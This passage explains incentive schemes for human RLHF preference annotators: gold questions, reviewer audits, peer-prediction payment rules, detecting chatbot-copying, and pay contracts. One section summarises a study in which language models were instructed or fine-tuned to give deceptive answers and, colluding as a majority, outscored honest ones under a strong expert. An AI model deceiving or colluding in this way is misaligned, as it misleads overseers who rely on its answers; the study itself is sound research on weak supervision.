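Another option is to damage a good answer, for example by deleting the bleeding warning from the warfarin answer and adding enough harmless text to keep the length the same. The company then knows which answer is better without asking a reward model. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite 2011 work by Oleson and colleagues, who generated gold questions automatically by altering data that people had already labelled, and used manual audits to decide what to change.

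If annotators can mark a tie, a pair of identical answers makes a gold question whose correct answer doesn't depend on taste. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included such pairs, and in one round 15 of 16 judgements gave them the top similarity score. But identical pairs catch only annotators who are barely paying attention, and they are easy to recognise as tests.

### Checking the reviewer

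Many companies have a second person review annotators' work, and that reviewer can be careless too. If the reviewer's attention rate is ηᵣ, the chance of agreement becomes

P(agree) = (1 + c · η · ηᵣ)/2

The agreement rate depends on the two attention rates only through their product. When c is 0.3, an annotator who reads every pair and a reviewer who reads 80% of them agree 62% of the time. They would agree just as often if the annotator read 80% and the reviewer read every pair. The company can't tell from the agreement rate which of them was guessing, but the annotator usually bears the consequences.

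Rotating reviewers helps show whether low agreement comes from the annotator or the reviewer. If ten annotators all agree less often with one reviewer than with the others, the reviewer is the likelier cause. That reviewer may be careless, or may be careful but have unusual taste, which lowers c. Repeated pairs can help distinguish the two, since a careful reviewer with unusual taste should still give fairly consistent answers.

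The formula assumes that the reviewer judges each pair without seeing the annotator's label. A reviewer who sees the label first can approve everything and produce perfect agreement. The label may influence even a conscientious reviewer, as GPT-4's suggestions influenced annotators when Schroeder and colleagues showed them. A blind review takes longer because the reviewer has to compare the answers from scratch, but it gives the company a second independent judgement.

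A second layer of review adds much less work than the first. Suppose ten annotators label 1,000 pairs each per week and a reviewer repeats 300 from each. The reviewer's 3,000 labels add 30% to the original 10,000. A senior expert who checks 300 of the reviewer's labels adds only another 3%.

The senior expert's taste then becomes the standard for everyone below. Liu, Wang and colleagues ask how to assess the expert but do not answer the question. Having several senior experts label the same pairs independently is a partial answer. If they disagree on a pair, it is a poor basis for judging anyone else, and the company can leave it out of audits and gold questions while keeping it in the training data.

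## Scoring annotators against one another

A company that doesn't want one expert's taste to set the standard can compare annotators with each other. The simplest method is to give two people the same item and pay both when their labels match. This needs no answer key, but people can match without reading anything. If they all always pick the first answer, their labels always match and they earn the maximum.

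Paying annotators for agreement also discourages them from honestly reporting anything unusual. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator who expects colleagues to mark nearly every submission acceptable, and so marks one acceptable even though it looks weak.

Suppose annotators label chatbot answers as safe or unsafe, 90% of the answers are safe, and each annotator judges correctly 80% of the time. Most "unsafe" judgements are mistakes about safe answers. An annotator who judges an answer unsafe should expect a colleague to agree only 38% of the time, so the label "safe" is more likely to earn the payment for agreement.

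### Three ways to reward an informative label

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to pay annotators the most for honest labels when there is no answer key. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the idea in 2005. Their rule pays an annotator according to how well their label predicts another annotator's label.

In the safety example, a colleague has a 38% chance of labelling the answer "unsafe" if the annotator judged it unsafe, and a 22% chance if the annotator judged it safe. The company converts the annotator's label into the matching forecast and scores it against the colleague's actual label. The scoring rule, such as the logarithm of the probability given to the colleague's label, pays the most on average for the true probability. An annotator who judged the answer unsafe believes the 38% forecast, so the honest label has the highest expected pay. Chen, Feng and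 Yu (2024) note a drawback in *Carrot and Stick*, which is that the company must already know how annotators' judgements relate to one another.

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) gets that information from the annotators. Each gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The main part of the score for an answer is

log(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is an average of everyone's predictions. If 30% choose the short answer but the average prediction was 20%, choosing it earns log(30/20), or 0.41. Choosing the long answer earns log(70/80), or −0.13. People who hold a view tend to think it more common than others do, so each expects their own view to beat the average prediction. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

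This rule can favour a minority answer, which makes it attractive for matters of taste. But annotators must also predict other people's choices on every item, which adds work, and the actual share choosing each answer means little when only two or three people label each pair.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) needed neither predictions nor prior knowledge, because they used several items at once. Their score is

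(matches on the same item) − (matches across different items)

with both terms measured as rates. For the second term, the company compares an annotator's label on one item with a colleague's label on another. In the safety example, an annotator who judges an answer unsafe and says so has a 38% chance of matching a colleague on that answer and a 26% chance of matching the colleague's label on some other answer, for an expected score of 0.12. Saying "safe" instead gives 62% minus 74%, or −0.12. If everyone says "safe" every time, both rates are 100% and the score is zero.

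If all annotators swapped the two labels, they would earn as much as if they were honest. According to Chen and colleagues, no payment rule can prevent this without additional knowledge about the labels. Such a conspiracy seems unlikely, and a few gold questions would expose it.

### Why copying a chatbot pays best

The subtraction removes the reward for always giving the same answer, but it doesn't stop annotators from sharing a source. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for half the items and "no" for the other half, and each honest annotator is right 80% of the time. Two honest annotators match on the same item when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Their answers to two different items match half the time. Honest work therefore scores 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

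Two annotators who copy the same chatbot match on every item. If the chatbot says "yes" half the time, their answers to different items match half the time, so each scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Copying pays nearly three times as much as doing the work, even if the chatbot is no more accurate than a person.

Annotators can benefit from copying a chatbot's answers without coordinating. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to people's, one copier among honest colleagues scores 0.18, the same as an honest worker but without the effort. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the copier scores 0.24.

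### Conditioning on the requester's own chatbot

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, repair the rule by having the requester, the company that wants the labels, ask a chatbot too. For each annotator, the method works as follows:

1. The requester has its own chatbot label the items, and sorts them into groups by the chatbot's answer.
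2. For each item the annotator labelled, the requester randomly picks a colleague who labelled the same item. The annotator gains a point if their labels agree.
3. The requester then picks another of the colleague's items from the same group. The annotator loses a point if the label from the first item agrees with the colleague's label on this second one.
4. The requester averages the results within each group, weights each average by the group's share of all items, and adds them up.

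With more than two possible labels, two labels count as agreeing if they appear on the same item more often than chance would produce within the group. Neighbouring ratings on a five-point preference scale might therefore count as agreement.

In the yes/no example, suppose the requester's chatbot is also right 80% of the time. Among items where it said "yes", an honest annotator says "yes" 68% of the time. Two honest annotators still match on the same item with probability 0.68, but they now match across different items with probability 0.68² + 0.32², or about 0.565. Their score falls to about 0.115. Annotators who copied the chatbot gave the same label to every item in the group, so they match equally often on the same item and on different ones:

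| Annotator and colleague | Original score | Score within chatbot groups |
|---|---|---|
| Both work honestly | 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 | 0.68 − 0.565 = 0.115 |
| Both always say "yes" | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Both copy the chatbot | 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Annotator copies, colleague works | 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 | 0.68 − 0.68 = 0 |

Copying scores zero only if the requester's chatbot gives exactly the answers that the annotators copied. Suppose two annotators share a list of answers that differs from the requester's on 10% of the items in each group. They still match each other on every item, but across different items they match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. Their score is therefore 1 − 0.82, or 0.18, which is again higher than the score for honest work. In this example, copying scores higher once the shared list differs from the requester's on more than about 6% of items.

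The same calculation applies to shortcuts that don't involve chatbots. If two annotators always choose the longer answer, and the company randomises which answer comes first, they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 under the original rule. The company can see which answer is longer, so it can reduce that score to zero by grouping the pairs by length. If careful annotators prefer the longer answer half the time, as in the earlier examples, grouping by length does not lower their scores. Zhang and colleagues did not test this extension of the method.

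### Assumptions and detection results

Zhang and colleagues give two guarantees. The broader one holds up to a small error and covers every way an annotator might combine their own judgement with a chatbot's answer. It requires that, once the requester knows its own chatbot's answer, the answers annotators copy carry almost no further information about the truth or about each other. The narrower guarantee covers annotators who work on some items and guess or copy on the rest. It requires only that, within the groups, honest annotators agree with each other more than copiers agree with honest annotators or with other copiers. Both guarantees assume that the items are independent and drawn from the same distribution, and the method pools data on the assumption that annotators are alike.

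To test these conditions, the researchers used two existing datasets. In one, five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers had rated each of 3,459 social media comments for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. In the other, two ordinary annotators and two experts from Prolific had labelled each of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, labelled the same items three times each.

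The broader condition failed because even separate runs of one model shared information that a third run did not capture. The narrower condition generally held when the requester used the same model as the copiers. The exception was GPT-4, one of the strongest models tested, on the preference pairs, the task most like RLHF labelling. Two separate GPT-4 runs agreed more closely than two people did, with 0.256 for GPT-4 and 0.225 for people on the study's measure of association. That measure is on twice the scale of the scores in the table, so honest annotators paired with each other would earn about 0.11, and two GPT-4 copiers could earn up to 0.13.

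Conditioning still helped identify copiers when they were a minority. The researchers replaced up to 20% of the annotators with each of three kinds of cheater: simulated copiers, random guessers, and people who usually gave the most common label. They then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen original annotator would score higher than a randomly chosen cheater. On preference pairs with GPT-4 copiers, that chance was 85% with conditioning, 70% under a multi-label version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, and 65% under plain agreement. In the least favourable tenth of the simulated workforces, it was at most 77% with conditioning and at most 43% under the multi-label rule, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

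On preference pairs where the copiers used GPT-3.5, a standard statistical method from 1979 did better than conditioning (96% against 91%). The method estimates the correct labels and each annotator's error rate together. It also works well when cheaters are few or each uses a different model, because they then stand out from the other annotators.

An 85% chance of ranking two people correctly is too low to justify dismissing annotators automatically. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flagged half the cheaters would also flag about 7% of honest annotators. In a workforce of 100 with ten cheaters, the company would flag five cheaters and about six honest people. The true error rate for honest people could be somewhat different, since some of the original annotators may have been cheating already.

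A company may not know which chatbot its annotators use. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each annotator once for each candidate model and keeping the lowest score. An honest annotator should score well every time, while a copier should score badly for the model they copied. In simulations where copiers chose between two models, this was the most robust of the methods tested.

The method can't reliably stop someone who forms an honest judgement and then blends it with the chatbot's. The researchers construct a case in which two annotators earn more by saying "no" only when both their own judgement and the chatbot's answer are "no". They consider such strategies impractical because the annotator has already done the work. But people may blend the two without meaning to cheat, as annotators apparently did when they saw GPT-4's suggestions in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues.

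### When pay is a bonus or annotators dislike risk

All these guarantees concern the average score, so they make honesty the best choice for annotators whose pay rises in proportion to their score and who don't mind risk. A company changes the incentive if it pays a fixed bonus above a cut-off or removes people who fall below one.

Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, show the problem with two items. Under the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh, an annotator gets the lowest possible score, −1, by giving the two items different labels and disagreeing with the colleague on both. In the yes/no example, an honest annotator scores 1 with probability 23%, −1 with probability 5%, and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.18. Someone who always says "yes" always scores 0, so a company that removes anyone with a negative score could remove an honest annotator but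 would never remove this one.

Scoring annotators on more items makes honest ones less likely to score below zero, but how much it helps depends on the task. After 50 items, honest annotators in this example would almost never have a negative score. But on preference pairs where 70% of people favour the same answer, careful annotators match 58% of the time and average only 0.08. About one in eight would still score below zero after 50 pairs, while someone who always picked the first answer in a fixed order would score 0.

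The paper's remedy is a stronger standard called stochastic dominance. For every possible cut-off score, an honest annotator must have at least as good a chance of reaching it as a dishonest one. Honesty is then the best choice for any annotator who prefers higher scores, whatever the bonus scheme or the annotator's attitude to risk.

A lottery can meet this standard. The company converts the score into a probability of winning a fixed prize. In the two-item example, a score of −1 becomes a 0% chance, 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 100%. Honest annotators win 59% of the time, compared with 50% for those who always say "yes". Because there are only two outcomes, a higher average score always means a better chance of the prize. Miller and colleagues had already proposed such lotteries for people who dislike risk.

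A lottery makes pay depend more on luck. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues measure a rule's sensitivity, or how much the average score responds to effort relative to the score's random variation. Turning plain agreement on 100 items into a single lottery cuts sensitivity by a factor of ten. Splitting the items into groups and holding a small lottery for each restores some of the lost sensitivity.

They also propose a rule without lotteries, called enforced agreement, for tasks with two labels. The company decides in advance how many times each label should appear. If the target is 50 of each and an annotator says "yes" 60 times, the company changes ten randomly chosen "yes" labels to "no" for scoring, then pays for plain agreement, so overusing the common label no longer helps. In simulations with 50 annotators and 500 items, this rule combined with a threshold bonus needed the smallest total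 payment to elicit a given level of effort. The guarantee doesn't extend to three or more labels.

Enforced agreement does not protect against copying, because two annotators who copy a chatbot that answers "yes" half the time already meet the 50–50 target and agree on everything. A company that pays threshold bonuses and suspects copying would need a rule that solves both problems. It could apply the lottery to the conditioned score, but the loss of sensitivity would add noise to an already noisy measure.

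### Several answers to the same prompt

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule assumes that items are interchangeable before anyone reads them. This assumption is reasonable when each preference pair comes from a different prompt and the answers appear in random order. It fails when annotators compare several answers to one prompt, because the comparisons are linked. If answer A beats B and B beats C, A probably beats C.

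*Carrot and Stick* bases payment on those links. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B. That suggests A is strong and B is weak, so other people should be more likely to prefer a third answer, C, over B than over A. The annotator's payment rises if a colleague who compared C with B chose C, and falls if a colleague who compared C with A chose C. The company may need up to six times as many comparisons to provide all the necessary links, although many of those comparisons would also be useful as training data.

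The researchers tested the rule on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% of these people would have earned a positive payment for their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The researchers chose people with similar backgrounds to limit differences in taste, but they report that the rule also worked in less uniform groups.

If annotators rank all the answers to a prompt, the company can pay them for each pair of answers they put in the same order as a colleague. Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that honest ranking then satisfies stochastic dominance, provided that colleagues are honest and everyone's judgements are noisy versions of one true order. The payment needs no subtraction, because an answer's label doesn't indicate whether it is likely to win.

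Annotators could still agree on a fixed ranking in advance. The paper's remedy is to shuffle and rephrase the answers for each annotator, so that "the first answer" differs from one annotator to another. But shuffling can't stop annotators from ranking by length, and the proof assumes that their reports depend only on their own judgements of quality.

### Language models as the participants

Language models don't tire of labelling, and researchers can observe what they do under different rules. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to models' written answers. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The participant whose answer it saw earns

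log P(target answer | source answer) − log P(target answer)

The source answer therefore scores well if it makes the target answer easier to predict. The expert doesn't need to know which answer is right.

In the main experiment, the participants were four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores then recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on direct judgements of quality worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

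Weak experts were often better than strong ones at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because a weak expert depends on another participant's answer, so an honest answer helps it more and a misleading one does more damage, while an expert that can solve the problem itself gains little from the answer. Scores correlated with correctness at 0.19 when the expert had 500 million parameters but at −0.16 when it had 7 billion, so a company that upgraded the expert could end up rewarding wrong answers.

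The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 across mathematical topics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. These results are discouraging for RLHF, which developers rely on most where answers are hard to verify. Collusion was also a problem. With one 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones once they made up half of the group, though a much smaller expert was less vulnerable to this.

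### Using peer scores in practice

A peer score needs many shared items to detect small lapses. In the yes/no example, guessing on 20% of items lowers an annotator's average score from 0.18 to 0.144, a difference that equals two standard errors only after about 680 shared items. On preference pairs where 70% of people favour the same answer, reaching two standard errors takes about 3,800 shared items. The annotators in the preference dataset that Zhang, Pang and colleagues used had labelled about 180 pairs each. Full-time copying is much easier to detect. In the yes/no example, about 60 shared items separate a copier from an honest annotator by two standard errors, if the requester has the chatbot that the copier used.

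Peer scoring also requires at least two labels for every scored item. This adds almost no cost if the company already collects several labels per pair. If it collects only one, the labeling cost for those pairs doubles, although the second label also goes into the training data.

None of these rules protects an annotator whose taste differs from most people's. Subtracting matches across items protects honest reports of a rare label, such as "unsafe", but only if other annotators tend to see the same thing. If 70% of people prefer the shorter answer in each pair, a careful annotator with the opposite taste, like the expert in the earlier audit example, scores −0.08, while someone who flips a coin scores 0. The annotator would earn more by guessing what others like, which would remove a real preference from the company's data.

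*Carrot and Stick* acknowledges the same difficulty for polarised groups, such as early and late adopters ranking a phone's features. Scoring annotators against colleagues with similar tastes would help, but the company would have to identify those groups without letting annotators choose a convenient one. Repeating some pairs is a partial check, as it is for reviewers with unusual taste.

The human evidence for these rules comes from simulations and from labels that people had given for other purposes. In these studies, no annotator knew the rule, earned money under it or could look for a way round it. A company could test whether annotators would find one by paying two randomly chosen groups under different rules and having experts judge a sample of the labels without knowing which group each came from. The trial would need to last long enough for annotators to share what they learn about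 the rules.

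## Turning a quality measure into pay

A company that scores each annotator's quality has to decide how much of their pay should depend on the score. If the score barely affects pay, annotators gain little by being careful. If it affects pay a lot, a few unlucky checks can cost a careful annotator money, and annotators want higher pay in return for that risk. Economists study this trade-off with the principal-agent model, in which a principal (here the company) pays an agent (the annotator) for effort it cannot see.

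### The company's problem

Liu, Wang and colleagues apply the model to preference labelling. The company announces a pay rule, and the annotator then chooses an attention rate η and labels a fixed number of pairs. The company checks n of them. The annotator passes each check with probability (1 + cη)/2, where c is larger for a more informative check. This is the same formula that applied to both expert audits and repeated pairs.

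The annotator chooses η to maximise the average of

G(w) − E(η)

where w is the payment, G is how much the annotator values it, and E is the cost of effort. E rises with η, at least as steeply at high attention rates as at low ones. G rises with pay but flattens out, so the annotator would rather have a certain $72 than a gamble that pays $72 on average. The company wants good labels at low cost, and maximises μ(η) − w, where μ is the value of the labels.

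If the company could see η, it would pay a fixed sum for the attention rate it wanted, and the annotator would bear no risk. Liu, Wang and colleagues judge each pay rule by how much worse off it leaves the company than in this ideal case. The shortfall is roughly proportional to the variance of the annotator's pay, because the company has to compensate the annotator for uncertainty.

Suppose that paying attention to a batch costs the annotator 50η² dollars in effort, that the time is worth another $40, and that the company wants η to be 0.8. With η in plain view, it would pay $72. With a check whose c is 0.9, an annotator at that attention rate passes 86% of checks on average, and the company could use either of two simple contracts:

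- A linear contract pays $8 plus $1.78 for each percentage point above a 50% pass rate, which comes to about $72 at 86%. The rate is $1.78 because raising η from 0.80 to 0.81 costs about 80 cents in effort and raises the expected pass rate by 0.45 points.
- A threshold bonus pays a base of about $27 plus $50 if the annotator passes at least 80% of the checks.

If annotators didn't mind risk, the linear contract would reach the ideal with a single check. But the annotator would receive $97 for passing the check and owe the company $81 for failing it, so risk matters in practice.

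### Why better checking lowers effort under a bonus

More checks reduce the role of luck, but under a fixed bonus they also lead annotators to work less hard. With a pass mark of 80% and a $50 bonus, the annotator in the example does best with an η of about 0.81 when the company checks 50 items, 0.77 when it checks 200 and 0.73 when it checks 800. As n grows further, η falls towards 0.67, where the expected pass rate is exactly 80%.

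The annotator needs a safety margin above the pass mark when there are few checks, but with more checks a smaller margin is nearly as safe, and any effort beyond it earns nothing. The company can restore η to 0.8 by raising the pass mark, but the annotator will still work close enough to the new mark to miss the bonus occasionally.

Let z be the annotator's margin, measured in standard errors of the pass rate. The annotator stops adding effort when a little more of it costs as much as it earns:

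B · √(I · n) · φ(z) = E′(η)

B is the bonus, φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and E′(η) is the cost of slightly more attention. I is the Fisher information, which measures how much information one check gives about η. If B and η stay fixed, φ(z) must shrink as 1/√n, so z grows only as √(log n). The chance of missing the bonus is about φ(z)/z, so both it and the variance of pay shrink as 1/√(n log n).

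Under the linear contract, the reward for a little more attention is the same everywhere, so better checking gives the annotator no reason to ease off. The variance of pay is then

E′(η)² / (I · n)

and the company's loss shrinks as 1/n. For the example, with the company adjusting the pass mark to hold η at 0.8, the approximate figures are:

| Items checked | Standard deviation of linear pay | Chance of missing the bonus | Standard deviation of bonus pay |
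|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $8.70 | 10% | $14.90 |
| 200 | $4.40 | 4% | $9.90 |
| 800 | $2.20 | 2% | $6.60 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no other pay rule can make the loss shrink faster than 1/n, though a different rule might beat the linear contract by a constant factor. Liu, Cai and colleagues show that the slower rate for bonuses also applies beyond pass-or-fail checks, for example when the company estimates the average quality of an annotator's written answers.

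Someone who would give up 50 cents to avoid a coin flip for $10 would want about 40 cents to accept the risk of the linear contract at 50 checks, and a little over a dollar to accept the risk of the bonus. These amounts are small compared with a payment of $72, so a company might reasonably prefer whichever contract is easier to explain.

### When effort comes in steps

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) had earlier found the opposite ranking in *Monitoring with Rich Data*. They assume that the worker chooses among a limited number of effort levels, and prove that the employer's loss then shrinks exponentially with n under a threshold bonus but only as 1/n under linear pay. In one of their examples, hiring the worker would ideally cost 16.1 units. With 20 observations, the best linear contract costs 0.65 units more than that, while a well-chosen bonus costs at most 0.004 more.

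The difference arises because the annotator can't ease off gradually. Suppose an annotator can choose only an η of 0.4 or 0.8, with expected pass rates of 68% and 86%. The company can set the pass mark between those rates, and an annotator who chose 0.8 can't lower η slightly to get closer to the mark. The chance that this annotator fails therefore falls exponentially as n grows.

Frick and colleagues also find that the pass mark should be as lenient as possible, just above 68% in this example, because a strict mark makes pay riskier for people who do the work properly. A lenient mark helps careless people pass, but that matters only if it makes carelessness worth choosing, which enough checks can prevent. They cite a 1998 survey of firms that pay such bonuses, in which the most common answer was that 75% to 100% of workers receive them.

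Liu, Wang and colleagues consider continuous effort more realistic for labelling, since an annotator can cut effort slightly, for example by skimming one more pair in a hundred. That seems right for everyday lapses, but some choices are close to all-or-nothing, such as guessing every label or handing the account to someone else. A company could combine the two contracts by setting a lenient pass mark for keeping access to work, with pay that rises linearly above it.

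### A better check or more checks

For these checks, the Fisher information is

I = c² / (1 − c²η²)

At an η of 0.8, a check with a c of 0.9 gives information I of 1.68, and one with a c of 0.3 gives 0.096. The company would therefore need about 18 times as many of the weaker checks to get the same result from a linear contract. A c of 0.3 is plausible for an expert audit of close calls. Repeated pairs reach 0.9 only if careful people nearly always repeat their choices. Among the ten people who judged the same pairs twice, the estimated c was about 0.36, which gives an I of only 0.14.

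A weak check also makes contracts harsher. If c is 0.3, the linear contract in the example has to pay $5.33 per percentage point instead of $1.78, because attention has less effect on the pass rate. At 50 checks, the standard deviation of pay rises from $8.70 to about $37. A $50 bonus could not keep η at 0.8. The bonus would have to be at least $92, and at $92 an annotator with the desired attention rate would fail half the time.

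Liu, Wang and colleagues also compared the contracts numerically on the four preference datasets from their audit calculations. Linear pay closed the gap to the ideal faster than a bonus did, and repeated pairs generally did better than expert audits, especially where most pairs were close calls. The calculations assume that δ, the inconsistency of careful annotators, is 0.02, which strongly favours repeated pairs. The results come from the model and don't measure how real annotators behave.

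The most important thing the model leaves out is that annotators can raise their score without paying attention. Someone who always picks the longer answer passes every repeated pair. In the example, that person would earn $97 under the linear contract and $77 under the bonus, with almost no effort. Both amounts are more than a careful annotator earns on average. Linear pay gives better incentives when the score tracks attention, but it also pays more to people who game the test.

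### Paying for the effect on the model

A company could avoid some of these problems by paying annotators according to how much their labels improve the finished model. The obvious method is to train the model with and without one person's data and pay for the difference in performance. But if two people supply identical data, removing either person's copy makes no difference, so both would earn nothing even if the data were valuable.

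The Shapley value, a 1953 idea from game theory, divides the credit differently. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, apply it to training data and call the result Data Shapley. Imagine contributors adding their data one at a time, in random order, with the company retraining the model after each. A contributor's value is the average improvement at the moment their data arrives:

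value of i = average over all orders of V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)

Here S is the group that came before contributor i, and V is the performance of a model trained on a group's data. If two people have identical data, each comes first half the time and gets half the credit.

Ghorbani and Zou show that, up to a constant multiplier, this is the only rule that meets three conditions. Data that never changes performance has zero value. Two contributors whose data would have the same effect in every group have the same value. If performance is a sum of separate scores, a contributor's value is the sum of their values for each score.

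The exact calculation requires training a model for every possible group of contributors, which means over a billion models for 30 annotators. Ghorbani and Zou's shortcut samples random orders of annotators and stops going through each order once more data no longer improves the model by more than the noise in the test. With 100 annotators, 1,000 sampled orders could still require up to 100,000 training runs.

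The method was good at finding bad labels in small datasets. In three tests with 1,000 to 3,000 training items, Ghorbani and Zou deliberately mislabelled 10% to 20% of the items, and the mislabelled ones were among those with the lowest values. Removing one item at a time worked reasonably well in one test but was hardly better than random inspection in the other two.

Another experiment by Ghorbani and Zou shows why a low value is a poor reason to pay someone less. They measured how much data from each of 22 British health centres helped to predict disease, and the Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative value for colon cancer. They suggest its patients were unusual. Age was the strongest predictor elsewhere, but in Nottingham the ages of diagnosed and healthy patients did not differ significantly. If pay depended on these values, a centre could lose money even though it had recorded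 its patients accurately. Ghorbani and Zou say they do not propose paying people exactly what their data is worth by this measure.

*A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) cites a dozen studies that divide revenue among data sellers by Shapley value, but also says that calculating the value exactly takes a prohibitive amount of computation.

### Submitting the same data twice

Data can be copied for free, and copying raises a seller's Shapley value. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) gives the example of two sellers, A and B, who have identical data and each get half the revenue. If A submits a second copy under another name, each of the three identical contributions earns a third, so A collects two thirds. With nine extra copies, A would collect ten elevenths. The copies don't improve the model, so all of A's gain comes out of B's share.

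An annotator who controls several accounts could do this by submitting the same judgements from each. Agarwal and colleagues therefore add to the usual fairness conditions a requirement that a seller's data and all its copies together earn no more than the original would have earned alone, plus a small tolerance. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports that they reduce each Shapley value according to how similar the data is to everyone else's. It calls this remedy heuristic and proposes an alternative in which participants never receive one another's data.

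Reducing annotators' pay when their preference labels are similar would be hard to do fairly. When one response in a pair is obviously better, careful annotators give the same label, and the payment rule could treat their agreement as copying. The rule would also favour unusual labels, some of which are mistakes.

Agarwal and colleagues also designed their market for a different purpose. They assume that sellers already hold their data and can't improve it, so the market aims to divide revenue fairly among them and doesn't address how to persuade an annotator to read both answers.

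### Why preference data is hard to value this way

A company that trains on pooled labels faces several difficulties in tying pay to the value of each annotator's labels. One annotator's effect on the model is usually smaller than the noise in the evaluation, developers judge models by dozens of measures, and results arrive long after the work is done. The value of a label also depends on how strongly the company later optimises against the reward model.

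The three-answer example shows how large that dependence can be. Suppose one annotator's labels correct the score of the rare bad answer, moving it well below the others. The correction raises average acceptability by only about 0.015 when β is 0.1, because the policy already seldom gave the bad answer, but by about 0.345 when β is 0.005. By this measure, the same labels are worth 23 times as much under the stronger optimisation. The annotator has no control over β and probably never learns its value.

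The company could instead measure how much an annotator's labels improve the reward model's accuracy on held-out test pairs, which takes less compute because it avoids training a policy each time. But if the annotators who labelled the test pairs tend to favour length, labels from others who share that bias will raise the measured accuracy, and the company will pay them for spreading it.

### Pay set by a model's score

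The cheapest option is to skip retraining and have an existing model score the work. The company could pay for written answers according to a reward model's score, or for labels according to how often they match a reward model's choice. The contributor is then rewarded, as the policy is, for getting a higher score from an imperfect model.

The length-biased reward model from the earlier example scores the longer answer higher in every pair, so an annotator who always picks the longer answer matches it 100% of the time. If the better answer is longer in half the pairs, a careful annotator matches it only 50% of the time, the same as someone choosing at random. If the company trains its next reward model on labels from annotators who have learned to pick the longer answer, the preference for length will grow and displace the preference for quality.

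Actual reward models can be a poor basis for pay even without such a loop. An honest annotator paid for matching the public reward models in the study of personalised answers would have lost credit on about two in five of the pairs where people had a clear preference.

People who write answers can optimise for a quality measure more aggressively than people who choose between answers. A contributor could do best-of-n sampling by having a chatbot write many drafts, scoring them with a public reward model that resembles the company's, and submitting the highest-scoring one. The company can use a KL penalty to limit optimisation when it trains a policy, but the contributor stops only when another draft costs more than it is likely to add to their pay.

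Suppose scores follow a bell curve, pay rises by $5 per standard deviation, and each draft costs one cent. Going from 100 drafts to 200 raises the expected payment by about $1.19 and costs $1. Going from 200 to 400 raises it by about another $1.11 but costs $2. The contributor makes the most money somewhere between 100 and 400 drafts, whether or not the true quality of the highest-scoring draft has started to fall. Under a threshold bonus, the contributor would stop at the first draft that passed, which limits the optimisation but also removes any reason to improve the answer.

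On some platforms, whether a person is paid already depends on a model's performance. R, the mathematician on Outlier, earned nothing for questions the model solved too quickly, and the retail expert who turned to chatbots for help had a similar target. Neither account includes a measurement of how the resulting data affected a model.

The peer prediction study by Qiu, Carroll and Allen used language models in place of annotators. A company that based pay on the scores from the study's 7-billion-parameter expert would have rewarded wrong answers.

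A company can still use an automatic score to choose which work a person reviews, and base pay on that review. Contributors would then gain less from a high score, though they would still want one to avoid review. Reviewing some high-scoring work at random would reduce that incentive and reveal what the model tends to overrate.

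## Pay by volume and pay by quality compared

Liu and colleagues hold the number of pairs fixed when they compare contracts, so the annotator decides only how carefully to read. Under a piece rate, the annotator also decides how many pairs to label, and every minute spent reading one pair delays payment for the next.

### Why paying for volume costs attention

Economists call this a multitask problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduce it with a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents feared they would neglect creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

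In labelling, a company can count finished pairs exactly but sees little of the attention behind them. If effort on volume competes with effort on reading, the model by Holmstrom and Milgrom gives the best piece rate as

α = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the company of slightly more effort on volume, and B₂ is the value of slightly more effort on reading. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂, which comes from the annotator's cost of effort, measures how much effort on reading the annotator gives up for each extra unit of effort on volume.

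Suppose an extra label is worth 10 cents to the company, but producing it makes the annotator less careful with other labels, which loses the company 6 cents. The best piece rate is then 4 cents. If the loss is 12 cents, the formula gives a negative rate. Since annotators can always label fewer pairs, the company does best to pay a fixed wage and nothing per label.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result, that a fixed wage can be best even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. In their example, a builder is renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail, and the job is worthless without it. The builder will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and doesn't care how it is divided between speed and detail. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the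 builder than an hour spent on detail, so the builder puts all the effort into speed. Under a fixed wage, the builder is willing to divide the effort as the owner asks.

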